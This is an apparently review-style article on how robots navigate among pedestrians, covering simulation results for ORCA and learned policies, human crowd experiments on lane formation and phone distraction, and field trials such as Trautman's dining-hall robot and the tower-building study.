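Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, write that real pedestrians do not reliably do their half of the avoidance and that ORCA then fails. They did not test ORCA themselves, but cite Chen and colleagues' paper and the 2022 paper on CrowdAttn, which both tested it only among simulated people. Those tests are good evidence that ORCA fails when pedestrians do not do their half, but they do not show how often this happens with real people.

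*TASC* adds new evidence about pedestrians who respond a little to the robot. The simulated people follow a social force model and react to the robot only when it is within 2 metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them. They steer round it but never slow down. At the fastest walking speed in the simulation, someone who starts to react to a stationary robot has just over a second before contact.

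The robot trained for the equivalent of about 150 days. It then collided with someone in 4.5 per cent of runs with five people in a 10-metre square room, and in 17.4 per cent with ten. In 78 per cent of the collisions with ten people, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot, and in 94 per cent the robot was in the pedestrian's field of view. Malmir and colleagues conclude that in most of the collisions, people walked into a robot they had seen.

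Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision might be less than 2 seconds away. With ten simulated people, the collision rate rose from 17.4 to 30.9 per cent, and timeouts rose from 0.4 to 14 per cent, because people walked into the stationary robot. With a threshold of half a second, the collision rate was 16.4 per cent, slightly lower than without the rule. They still consider stopping the safer way to fail among real people, who would be expected to slow down or walk round the robot.

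A robot that trains in such a crowd has little reason to learn to wait. The scoring also discouraged waiting, because the robot lost 50 points for running out of time, the same as for hitting someone. If it would otherwise time out, any chance of getting through made the attempt worthwhile. Malmir and colleagues therefore attribute the low timeout rate and the high collision rate to the same incentives.

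### Crowds denser than those in training

A robot may also meet more people than it did in training. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained robots with 11 to 16 people in a square 3 metres wide, then tested them with up to 21. The table shows how often the robot arrived without touching anyone. PSS-Social is the paper's new method, and LSTM-RL and DS-RNN are other learned methods.

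| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| LSTM-RL | 91% | 86% | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| ORCA | 95% | 93% | 88% | 84% | 75% |
| Social force | 43% | 41% | 36% | 30% | 29% |
| DS-RNN | 44% | 36% | 28% | 22% | 12% |
| SARL | 47% | 34% | 28% | 17% | 10% |

ORCA performed as well as the new method in the sparsest crowd but worse as the crowd grew, partly because it froze more often. PSS-Social was stationary less than 1 per cent of the time. ORCA and the social force model had one advantage, which was that they received everyone's exact position and velocity.

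Some of the learned methods' failures may stem more from the networks' inputs than from people's behaviour. A network of this kind has a fixed number of slots for data about nearby people. If training never includes more than 16 people, any further slots stay blank, so the network never receives real values in them during training. When Zhang and colleagues let their own network use these slots, its success rate fell from 95 per cent with 15 people to 25 per cent with 17 and 2 per cent with 21. Limiting its input to a certain number of the nearest people prevented this collapse. A developer who tested only at the training densities would have seen no difference between the two versions.

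The high success rates are surprising at this density. Twenty-one people in 9 square metres is 2.3 per square metre, almost three times the density at which all the autonomous planners in Trautman's dining hall failed. If the people and the robot were each half a metre wide, they would cover nearly half the floor. Zhang and colleagues say only that a rule-based controller moves the pedestrians, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the pedestrians making way. With 21 people, the robot reached its destination in more than 99 per cent of runs, but in about one in eight it had touched someone on the way.

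### Pairing policies that trained separately

In all these tests, the experimenter wrote the rule that the pedestrians follow, but two robots from different companies would each have learned their own way of passing. Even two training runs of the same software can produce different habits, because they start from different random numbers (seeds). A policy that has learned to pass on the left and one that has learned to pass on the right may each do well with copies of themselves but block each other. Coordinating with a partner without having met or trained with it before is called zero-shot coordination.

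In *Nocturne*, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated cars in traffic scenes taken from real recordings. Policies from one training seed drove half of the cars, and policies from another seed drove the rest. They found no apparent coordination problem in the mixed traffic, but they limit this finding to their cars' skill level, which was far below that of human drivers. A problem could emerge as the cars improve. Roads also settle many choices that agents on an open floor have to make themselves, and every car spent its first second following a human driver's recorded path, so many cars may already have had compatible roles when the policies took over.

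*Habitat 3.0* (2023) pairs simulated household robots with ten unfamiliar partners on a tidying task. Robots collided less often with partners that followed a planner than with partners that had learned their behaviour. The partners used in training differed mainly in which objects they moved, and the paper suggests that varying other traits, such as walking speed, might help.

Policies can also be incompatible when each has a sensible plan. In a bridge-crossing game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two language models devised incompatible ways to decide who goes first. Testing a policy only with copies of itself cannot reveal this problem, because every copy uses the same method. A policy that succeeds among other kinds of agents may still fail with copies of itself, as SICNav did when it collided with its copies.

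## Experiments on how walking people avoid one another

Most simulated pedestrians either do half of the avoiding, as ORCA prescribes, or ignore the robot. Experiments without robots show how people divide the avoiding between themselves.

### How two walkers share the avoiding

In experiments by Moussaïd and colleagues, a volunteer walked along a corridor and passed someone who was standing in the middle or coming the other way. Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas (2022), in *Body and mind*, fitted a computer model of pedestrians to the recorded paths. When both people were walking, each moved aside earlier and less far than someone passing a stationary person. In the fitted simulation, which closely matches the average paths, two walkers begin to turn aside when they are about 6 metres apart. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres a second each, they would otherwise touch about two seconds later.

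So people do share the work on average, but the average doesn't show how each pair divided it. If two people have to move half a metre between them, the mean is 25 centimetres each whether both always move 25 centimetres or one of them, chosen at random each time, moves the full 50. In *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) had 45 pairs walk straight at each other and observed that sometimes one person moved clearly aside while the other did not. The equal share assumed in RVO may therefore be a fair estimate for people in general but wrong for a particular person.

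People standing still also make room for others. Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas describe experiments in which someone walked through a stationary group. Even when the group was dense, the people ahead stepped sideways and opened a path before the walker reached them. Trautman's cooperative planner relies on this kind of behaviour, though in these experiments, too, the walker was a person rather than a robot.

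Walkers can also cross the circle on which simulated ORCA robots deadlocked. In another experiment that Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas cite, people stood evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 5 or 10 metres and all set off for the opposite side at once. They soon left the straight line, took various detours and got across without any serious near misses.

### Three phone users in a crowd of 54

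When two crowds meet head-on, they usually sort themselves into lanes of people going the same way. MIT's *Mathematicians uncover the logic behind how people walk in crowds* explains that as soon as something like a lane appears, the people around it either join it or have to move aside and walk parallel to it. Nobody needs to plan this. Even tiny particles driven in opposite directions form lanes, because a particle that ends up behind another going the same way has fewer collisions. Lanes alone therefore don't prove that people anticipate each other's movements.

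Murakami, Feliciani, Nishiyama and Nishinari (2021), in *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds*, tested whether anticipation matters by interfering with it. Two groups of 27 volunteers, one in yellow hats and the other in red, walked towards each other while a camera filmed from above (Yirka, 2021, *Experiments show distracted pedestrians can slow people behind them*). The volunteers were students, and the walkway, on the University of Tokyo campus, was about 9 metres long (Greenwood, 2021, *If you look at your phone while walking*). In some trials nobody used a phone, while in others three people in one group, either at the front or farther back, had to do single-digit sums on their phones as they walked.

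Without phones, the students formed lanes almost immediately. Three phone users at the back made no difference to how the groups passed each other. With the same number at the front, the whole group slowed down sharply, and clear lanes took longer to form.

The phone users took big sideways steps and dodged people in ways that were rare in the other trials. The attentive students walked less smoothly too. Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas reanalysed the recorded paths, measuring how quickly each person's direction of movement changed. Compared with the trials without phones, the people behind the phone users turned more suddenly, and so, to a lesser extent, did the people walking towards them.

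The position of the phone users mattered because the people at the front have to find a way through the oncoming group, and those behind follow their path. A phone user at the back only has to follow the person ahead, but one at the front affects everyone who follows. Testing phone users only at the back would have made them seem harmless.

Three people are about 6 per cent of a crowd of 54, which is not unrealistically high. Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas cite a 2020 study in Athens in which 17 per cent of pedestrians near road crossings were busy with a phone or similar device.

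Murakami, in *A cognitive framework to understand pedestrian crowd behavior based on mutual anticipation*, claims that distracted walkers affect other people's movements and reduce pattern formation. Yirka makes the stronger claim that a single person could prevent lanes from forming. Three people were distracted at once in the experiment, so it doesn't establish that one would be enough, and "prevent" is too strong if the lanes merely formed later. In a separate corridor experiment, *Experimental Study on the Effect of Using Smartphones on Pedestrian Flow*, lanes formed in every trial, but the walkers' paths were more chaotic when they used phones.

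The Tokyo students also had to keep doing sums, whereas someone reading messages on the street can look up as a crowd approaches. Walking 9 metres at a normal pace takes less than seven seconds, so the trials show how a disturbance begins but not how long it would last in a continuous stream of people. Researchers can watch a crowd for longer in a ring-shaped corridor, such as the one in *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds* (2012), because people can keep walking around it.

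### Eyes, heads and late reactions

People using a phone notice less of what others are doing, and others can no longer see from their gaze where they are about to go. After the crowd experiment, the researchers suggested that the missing gaze information might explain why attentive walkers had trouble, Greenwood reports.

Murakami and colleagues (2022) then separated the two effects by studying pairs. Two people walking towards each other matched their movements and timing until they had passed, without being asked to. According to Univ Journal, this coordination fell significantly when one of them used a phone. In other trials, one person wore mirrored sunglasses, which blocked eye contact but let the wearer watch the other person. Sato and colleagues report that coordination got worse only with the phone.

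People can avoid each other without eye contact. In *Waiting and walking with strangers*, people who set off together adjusted to each other's pace and direction while avoiding direct eye contact. Gaze can still be useful when it is visible. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* cites work by Nummenmaa and colleagues, who found that people infer where an oncoming pedestrian is heading from where that person is looking.

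Sunglasses hide the eyes but not the direction of the head. Someone reading a phone usually looks down, so the attentive partner may have lost a cue that the sunglasses left intact. Sato and colleagues used motion capture to look for such cues. Each pair walked along the centre line of a 6-metre lane and could leave the line only in a zone in the middle, which was either 20 or 80 centimetres long. Both people moved the same way at nearly the same moment in 9.2 per cent of 849 encounters with the short zone and 8.3 per cent of 844 with the long one.

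The two people's heads turned in different directions earlier in smooth encounters than in hesitant ones. This difference appeared about 0.4 seconds before the first clear sidestep with the short zone, and about 0.3 seconds before it with the longer one. The shoulders and hips differed only with the longer zone, and only in about the last tenth of a second before the sidestep. Sato and colleagues conclude that reading the other person's head movements is critical to avoiding a collision.

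The timing doesn't fully support that conclusion. A sidestep counted as clear only when someone was about 23 centimetres from the centre line, and a person drifting sideways at half a metre a second takes almost half a second to get that far. The walkers may therefore already have been moving to different sides when their heads turned apart. If so, the head movement was an early part of the avoidance, and the data don't show whether the other person used it.

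The hesitation rates don't apply to ordinary corridors either. The setup made people wait until they were about a metre apart, and in a pilot study with zones of 140 centimetres or more, people avoided each other so easily that they rarely hesitated. The results aren't directly comparable with those of *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, because the two studies define hesitation differently.

Late reactions could explain much of the phone effect even if no cue is missing. Phone users start to avoid a collision about half a second to a second later than other walkers. If two people are two seconds from meeting and one of them starts a second late, that person has half the time for the same sidestep and needs four times the sideways acceleration. The other person must either make up the difference or dodge at the last moment too.

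Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas simulated the Tokyo experiment on this basis. Their phone users reconsidered their movements every 0.3 seconds instead of every 0.1 and preferred a slightly slower walking speed of 1.2 metres a second. They were otherwise unchanged, and the attentive walkers could still predict their movements. The simulation reproduced the pattern of sudden turns, including those among the attentive walkers. Slow reactions are enough to produce the effect in the model, although the missing cues may also affect real walkers.

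### Attentive crowds that lose their lanes

A crowd can also fail to form lanes when everyone is paying attention. In *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, Bacik, Sobota and colleagues (2025) studied two opposing streams in which people don't all walk straight across. In their theory, which treats people as discs that have to get round each other, lanes can grow out of a mixed crowd only if the standard deviation of walking directions in each stream is less than about 13 degrees.

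A gymnasium experiment tested how the lanes in a crowd change as people's walking directions become more varied, with 83 volunteers in one session and 70 in another. The walking area was 8 by 6 metres, with five gates at each of the short ends. Each volunteer had a card listing which gate to enter and leave by, and the only other instruction was to avoid collisions. Without the volunteers knowing, the cards created five different spreads of direction, each repeated nine times in random order. As the spread increased, the lanes weakened, and they disappeared at about 16 degrees. The crowd also crossed more slowly without lanes. If the gates were equally wide, a person whose exit was two gates to the side of the one directly opposite walked at an angle of about 17 degrees, so the limit can be reached without extreme detours.

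The researchers had first suspected that a few people cutting across the flow might be to blame. Scientific American's *‘Chaos’ Angle Explains Why Pedestrian Traffic Snarls to a Stop* reports that they found no fixed number of such people at which the lanes broke down, and that the breakdown depended on how widely directions varied across the whole crowd. This is compatible with the Tokyo experiment, in which three phone users were enough to disturb a crowd. They were heading the same way as everyone else but reacted late, at the place where the lanes had to start, whereas someone who cuts across a crowd while watching where they are going can still do their share of the avoiding. An observer would therefore need to check the spread of walkers' directions to find the problem in the gymnasium, and their attention to find the one in Tokyo.

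The 13-degree limit does not hold for every crowd. The theory assumes that people meet two at a time, which is reasonable only in a fairly sparse crowd. In a dense crowd, manoeuvres involving several people can suppress lanes and eventually cause a jam, while in a very sparse one people may finish crossing before any lanes have formed. The limit also depends on how people dodge. When Bacik and colleagues made the discs in their model get round each other faster, even a small spread of directions stopped lanes from forming.

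Instructions that make people behave more alike can also change the lanes they form. Physics World's *Scientists explain why people in crowds sometimes form orderly lanes* describes earlier work by the same researchers, in which people told to try always to pass on the right still formed lanes, but the lanes tilted. The rule determined which way people dodged when they met, and their many small moves to the right added up to the tilt.

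Giving everyone the same rhythm made the lanes less robust. In *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians*, Tomaru, Nishiyama and colleagues (2024) had two groups of 24 people walk past each other 20 times at their own rhythm and 20 times to a metronome set to 120 beats a minute, close to the normal step rate. The walkers fell into step only with the metronome. They also wandered less to the side as they looked for a way through, and the crowd split into more and narrower lanes. More people then walked right beside the oncoming stream, and the time until two of them would collide if neither changed course was shorter.

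## Trials of robots among people

The people in these experiments made room for one another. To find out whether people would also make room for a robot, Trautman spent about three months driving one through the lunchtime crowd in a dining hall at Caltech. Trautman's thesis reports 488 runs, and a journal article on the trial followed in 2015.

### A robot at lunch

The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a drinks fountain. Diners cut across its route from all sides. At the busiest times there was about one person per square metre. Signs at the entrances warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Cameras on the ceiling tracked everyone, and the software made predictions for the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

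Diners hardly noticed an early version of the robot, a low wheeled base with a laptop and a single camera arm. Above about 0.3 people per square metre, it was practically invisible. Trautman built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet computer for a face. The tablet played a film so something on the robot was always moving. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres a second, about a fifth of walking pace.

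Four planners and a group of human drivers each made between 80 and 126 runs:

- The non-cooperative planner predicted where each person was heading, but not that anyone would respond to the robot.
- The full cooperative planner combined the same kind of individual predictions with interacting Gaussian processes, the joint model described earlier.
- The basic cooperative planner used the joint model with cruder individual predictions, which did not consider that a person might be making for any of several destinations.
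- The reactive planner drove only in a straight line. Ten times a second, it chose the highest speed at which it estimated the risk of a collision to be below 30 per cent.
- Six people drove the robot by remote control.

Trautman followed the robot with an emergency stop to keep it from hitting anyone. He stopped the robot when it came within 1 metre of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent because the robot or the person was making no progress towards avoiding it. A run that ended this way counted as unsafe.

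The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63 per cent of its 126 runs, the basic cooperative planner in 28 per cent of 89, and the full cooperative planner in 19 per cent of 108. The table shows the number of unsafe runs in each band of average crowd density.

| Density band | Non-cooperative | Basic cooperative | Full cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sparsest) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
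| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (densest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

At densities of about 0.3 people per square metre and above, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than half the time, rising to more than 80 per cent of the time from 0.55. The full cooperative planner was unsafe less than 30 per cent of the time at densities up to about 0.65. In the two densest bands, above roughly 0.8, every planner usually failed, and the human drivers also found it extremely difficult to get through.

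The overall percentages exaggerate the difference between the planners, because the non-cooperative planner faced denser crowds. Nearly half of its runs fell in the four densest bands, compared with only a fifth of the full cooperative planner's. If the full cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowds and kept its own rate in each band, it would have been unsafe in about 32 per cent of runs instead of 19. The same adjustment raises the basic version from 28 to about 42 per cent. After this adjustment, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the full version and one and a half times as often as the basic one. These are rough estimates, since some bands contain only a handful of runs. Even so, the basic version did better than the non-cooperative planner despite its cruder predictions of individuals, which supports Trautman's view that modelling cooperation mattered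 more than the quality of those predictions.

The reactive planner had a different problem. In a dense crowd it barely moved, and it drove on only when the room had emptied. As a result, none of its 80 runs had an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. When it found no safe speed it stopped completely, which made it hard for people to tell whether it was waiting for them or switched off. The cooperative robot kept turning on the spot while it looked for a way through, and Trautman thinks this made its intentions easier to read. Some of its advantage over the reactive planner may therefore have come from the turning and not from the model. (One diner made a game of it, moving round with the robot to stay in front of it.)

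At most densities, the full cooperative planner crossed the room almost as fast as the human drivers. The non-cooperative planner was also reasonably fast in the runs it finished, but in most of those runs people had left the middle of the floor open.

### Weaknesses of the dining hall trial

Trautman had designed the cooperative planners, and he alone judged when a collision was imminent. Someone who expects a planner to fail may stop it sooner. Trautman also reports no results for about 300 of the roughly 800 runs he attempted.

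He also walked within a few metres of the robot, and he accepts that this probably influenced the crowd. Some people may have been making room for him rather than the robot. He tried to behave the same way in every run, but that doesn't make the comparison fair, because a planner that expects people to make room benefits most from the extra room.

Many of the non-cooperative planner's failures involved walls. When it found no safe path among the diners, it sent the robot along the edge of the room. The robot, which tracked its position only from the turning of its wheels, could not steer precisely enough to stay clear of the wall. These failures were a consequence of freezing, but the totals combine stops near walls with stops near people, so 63 per cent is not the rate at which the robot nearly hit diners. In a wider hall, the same planner might have made long but harmless detours.

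Trautman also tried extensively to use reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO), but the robot was unsafe even with a single pedestrian. Sometimes it did not seem to respond to a person walking straight at it. He attributes this mainly to noise in the camera tracking data, which smoothing did not remove. He adds that people do not choose their velocities by the rule RVO assumes.

Small errors in measured position can cause large errors in estimated velocity. If the cameras place a woman 5 centimetres too far to the left, and a tenth of a second later 5 centimetres too far to the right, she appears to be moving sideways at 1 metre a second. The set of forbidden velocities may then jump from one side to the other between plans. So this failure is good evidence that RVO needs accurate measurements, but weak evidence about whether people do their half of the avoiding. Trautman acknowledged that a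 better implementation might work.

### More accurate predictions, similar navigation

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested whether better predictions of where people will go help a robot navigate among them. They used a robot that balances on a ball, in a laboratory space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. They ran the same planner with constant-velocity prediction and with S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. S-GAN predicts everyone's paths together, including the robot's. One version supplied a single possible future, and another supplied 20.

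The trials consisted of 120 runs in three conditions. In the first, three people walked naturally between the corners of the space. In the second, one person walked straight ahead and left the robot to do all the avoiding. In the third, one person started across the space, then suddenly turned back.

When the network predicted 20 futures, its average error was 0.26 metres for people walking naturally, compared with 0.39 for constant-velocity prediction. It was also more accurate in the other two conditions. Yet Poddar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to reach its goal. In simulation, constant-velocity prediction was more accurate, because pedestrians simulated with ORCA often walk in straight lines, but the greater accuracy again brought no clear benefit.

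They suggest two reasons. The first is that the network's errors were still often close to a metre, which is a lot in such a small space. The second is that the network predicted how people would move if the robot took the path the network had predicted for it, so those predictions no longer applied when the planner chose another path.

The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the network predicts. The charts for recorded and simulated crowds show the error of the best of the 20 futures, but a robot can't know in advance which one will be best. If the laboratory figures use the same measure, part of the improvement comes from having 20 guesses. With only one future, the network did worse than constant-velocity prediction in two of the three conditions.

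The result also does not prove that the predictions were equally useful. Each method had only 10 or 20 runs per condition, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. When the person walked straight on, the robot often but not consistently kept a greater distance with 20 predicted futures. Participants also told the researchers informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with the network.

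An earlier experiment with the same robot suggests how a planner can manage with crude predictions. Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Winding Through*, kept the constant-velocity prediction but rewarded the robot for making progress in passing people. They imagine a line from the robot to each person and measure how far it turns:

λ = (1/2π) Σ Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in the line's direction at each time step. When a robot and a woman pass each other, the line makes half a turn, from pointing ahead of the robot to pointing behind it, so λ is 0.5 if they pass on the right and −0.5 if they pass on the left. The planner prefers paths with a large average λ², regardless of the sign of λ. If the woman is already slightly to the robot's left, steering right turns the line further, while changing sides would first turn it back. The robot therefore tends to stay on the side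 it has begun to take.

This planner kept the robot further from people in 20 laboratory runs than a policy learned over millions of simulated episodes did in another 20, and the runs took about as long. But the walkers were three members of the research team who were told to treat the robot as a walking human, so the planner benefited from cooperation that it did not predict. Mavrogiannis and colleagues warn that people who are distracted or in a hurry would make the predictions inaccurate and the passing strategy harder to carry out.

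### Building towers beside a robot

Stratton and colleagues compared cooperative and non-cooperative predictions more directly, in the study of 80 people mentioned earlier. Half of them took part in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Each pair built towers from coloured blocks on six small tables around the edge of a room 3.5 metres square, so they kept crossing the room and getting in each other's way. The robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. Each pair did this five times, for about three and a half minutes at a time. The planning method stayed the same, but the prediction changed:

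- no prediction at all, so that the robot was blind to people
- everyone stands still
- everyone keeps their present velocity
- a neural network, the Human Scene Transformer, predicts the paths of the people and the robot together
- CoHAN, a cooperative planner, works out paths for the people and the robot together and assumes that they share the avoiding equally

The team's output was higher with the blind robot than with either cooperative method, although the researchers had expected those methods to raise it. They measured output by averaging how many goals per second each person and the robot completed. CoHAN did better than predicting that everyone stands still. More accurate predictions went with slightly lower output.

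The blind robot did well partly because the team's score averages the goals completed by the person and the robot. Suppose the person completes six goals a minute and the robot two, for an average of four. If the robot stops making way, it might complete four while the person drops to five. The average rises to 4.5, although the person gets less done. The blind robot is also easy to walk around at 0.3 metres a second, and because it never adapts, people can adjust to its fixed behaviour. People moved more smoothly beside it than beside any of the other robots, and one participant commented that it "seemed more predictable".

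Stratton and colleagues measured productivity, movement and people's impressions, but not the risk of injury. High output therefore doesn't show that a robot that ignores people is safe, and one heavier or faster than theirs could hurt someone.

The cooperative methods also differed from each other. With the neural network, people felt less discomfort than with the blind robot and moved more smoothly than with the two simple predictions. With CoHAN, they felt more discomfort than with the simple predictions and took less direct paths than with any other method. CoHAN was at some disadvantage, because it made only 8 plans a second, against 50 for the simple methods, and the researchers had switched off its ability to back away. They had checked in pilot trials, though, that 8 plans a second was enough for the robot to react in time.

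### Who made room for whom

To explain these results, Stratton and colleagues measured how much each side did to avoid collisions. Their measure, called responsibility, is positive when an agent's change of movement makes a predicted collision less likely and negative when it makes a collision more likely. It is zero when the agent does neither, or when no collision is predicted. The table gives the averages.

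| Site | Robot | Robot's responsibility towards people | People's responsibility towards the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Stretch, about 33 cm wide, 24.5 kg | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | PR2, about 67 cm wide, 227 kg | 0.183 | 0.024 |

At both sites the robot did significantly more to avoid collisions than the people, and the people in Toulouse did significantly more than those in Michigan. These figures are averages over whole trials, not responsibility shares as in RVO, where the two shares add up to one. A designer therefore can't infer from them that a robot should make 80 or 90 per cent of the avoiding movement.

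Prediction errors do help to explain CoHAN's poor results. In Michigan, its predictions were off by 1.51 metres on average, more than the 1.44 metres from assuming that everyone stands still. In Toulouse, its error was only 0.95 metres, close to the 0.93 metres for constant-velocity prediction. This difference would be expected if CoHAN's assumption of equal cooperation was less accurate in Michigan.

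The negative figure does not necessarily mean that people in Michigan were uncooperative. Probst and colleagues, who developed a similar measure, say theirs works best in open spaces, because it assumes that each agent would keep its present velocity if there were no encounter. In the tower-building task, people constantly turned towards tables. A person who turned to place a block on a table while the robot stood there would seem to be making a collision more likely, even if they were only doing their job. This probably happened often in Michigan, where people tended to reach around the small robot and it sometimes got stuck near the tables.

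How much of the avoiding people do also depends on how much the robot does. Probst and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a square among 20 pedestrians who all followed the same social force rule. When the robot ignored everyone, the pedestrians' median share of the avoiding was about 99 per cent. When it reacted only to things within 1 metre, their share was about 64 per cent and the robot's was 3 per cent. When it followed the same rule as the pedestrians, its share rose to 33 per cent. The pedestrians were equally willing to cooperate in all three cases. Similarly, people who do little to avoid a robot that readily avoids them might do more if the robot did less.

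Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the small robot easier to ignore, but they can't separate the effect of its size from the effects of other differences between the sites, such as culture and age. They also point out that the task simplifies real workplaces, and that they used the prediction models without adapting them to a cramped room.

### Faster robots and a common test

The robots in the dining hall and the tower-building study were very slow. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, tested one that drove itself at up to 2.5 metres a second. Each of 32 volunteers repeatedly walked towards it in a hallway 3.2 metres wide, which gave 477 usable runs. The robot drove itself using two versions of the social force model, neither of which predicted the person's path. The repulsion from people depended on distance in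 one version and on time to collision in the other, calculated as the distance divided by the speed at which the gap was closing. In other runs an operator steered the robot at a constant 1.4 or 2.8 metres a second, while the volunteers believed that it was driving itself.

The robot passed the person without a collision every time. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median comfort rating was 3 with the distance method and 4 with the time method, which made the robot keep further away but also drive more slowly near people. The volunteers were still slightly more comfortable when an operator steered the robot at 1.4 metres a second, although it came about as close to them and left less time to spare. They rated the operator's driving as smoother, and Jafari and colleagues think this explains the difference.

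The robot had no collisions in about 320 automatic runs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 1 in 100. The volunteers were alert, trusted robots more than most people do, and met this robot head-on with nobody else in the way. The researchers also ran the robot outdoors through a group of pedestrians, but only as a demonstration.

"Stability" in the title means that quantities such as the robot's velocity stay within bounds. Jafari and colleagues prove this on the assumption that a pedestrian's reactions can add only a limited amount of energy to the interaction. Under that assumption, the robot and the person cannot provoke each other into ever larger movements, but they can still collide while every velocity is within its bounds.

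Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because the robots, rooms and speeds differ. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested eight methods, including ORCA, on one robot. Thirty people took part in 320 runs covering eight kinds of encounter, in an area of 4 by 5 metres and with a top speed of 0.6 metres a second.

Two methods stood out. The more reliable was a version of the dynamic window approach, which chooses among the velocities a robot can reach in the next moment. This version puts a penalty on the space in front of a person, so the robot avoids cutting across their path. The other method, which had the best overall balance, samples many possible paths and penalises those on which a social force model predicts strong repulsion between the robot and the people.

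Trautman's reactive planner, modelled on the dynamic window approach, stalled in the lunchtime crowd. A method that is reliable among a few people can evidently fail in a dense crowd. Trepella and colleagues had also meant to include policies trained by reinforcement learning, but most of those they tried worked poorly outside simulation. One popular policy made only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer.

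### Why the results differ

Density may explain much of the disagreement. The tower-building room had 0.16 people per square metre, and the space where Poddar and colleagues tested three walkers had 0.19. In the dining hall, the non-cooperative planner became unsafe in most runs only at densities of about 0.3 or more, and no planner was unsafe in the sparsest crowds. The mathematical argument for cooperation also implies little benefit while there is still a way round everyone. Any mistakes a cooperative model makes about people's willingness to move still do harm in those conditions.

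Density can't be the whole explanation, because two people and a robot in a small room full of tables get in each other's way more than the density figure suggests. Not every robot needs a cooperative model in a busy place. The group-following robot that Zhu and colleagues tested in the science museum succeeded without one, often with about ten people around it, but 20 crossings are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 14 per cent.

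The trials also measured success differently. A robot that drives at people without seeing them can score well on output, but Trautman would have had to stop it whenever it came within a metre of someone who did not move. A cautious robot can score well on safety and poorly on output, so neither measure can replace the other.

The robot's body may also have mattered. Diners overlooked the first version in the dining hall, and people did less to avoid the small robot in Michigan than the large one in Toulouse. Both observations fit the idea that people make room only for a robot they notice or can't easily get around. But Trautman changed the body before the main trial and did not compare the planners on both versions.

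Methods called "cooperative" also differ in what they assume about people's cooperation. CoHAN assumes that people and the robot will cooperate equally, so it performs worse when they don't. Trautman's planners start from an assumption of cooperation but update it based on how people move, and the neural network was trained on recordings in which some people cooperated more than others. The results from Michigan are a good reason not to assume equal shares, but they don't justify predicting that nobody will respond. Stratton and colleagues themselves take them as support for models with unequal shares.

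Novelty could bias the results in either direction, because curious people may stop in front of a robot or politely stand aside for it. Diners photographed the robot with the sun hat, and the tower builders spent only about 17 minutes with their robot. The dining hall trial lasted long enough for regular customers to get used to the robot, but Trautman pooled the runs, so the results don't show whether people made more room for it in the third month than in the first.

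None of these trials compared cooperative and non-cooperative planners in equally dense crowds while also keeping judges unaware of which planner was in control and having nobody walk beside the robot. None tested a robot at normal walking speed in a crowd as dense as the one in the dining hall, where the robot moved at 0.3 metres a second and could stop almost at once. The evidence for modelling cooperation in dense crowds therefore comes mainly from one trial, in which the robot moved very slowly and its designer followed a few steps behind.

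## Delivery robots and driverless cars in public places

Trautman could stop his robot whenever a collision seemed imminent. A machine in public use usually has to detect problems itself, and driverless cars generally respond to uncertainty by stopping, according to Fortune (2025). Stopping is about the safest thing a machine can do on an empty floor, but when people are nearby, they see it stop and respond.

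### How people read a stop

For *Walking with Robots*, Barry Brown and two colleagues filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport for six hours. In one scene, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall when a robot stopped directly in front of them. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they arrived. They stopped too, and for a few seconds nobody moved. Then the passengers walked round the robot, some on each side, and it set off into the new path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull her child almost into a run to get past.

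The passengers could not tell whether the robot was giving way or was stuck. Brown calls this the halting problem (unrelated to the computer science problem of that name). He and two other researchers had described it earlier in driverless cars, using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) recounts one of the scenes. A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street. A car approached and slowed, and the adults waved it on, but it stopped next to them for 11 seconds. When they began to walk, the car began to move, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

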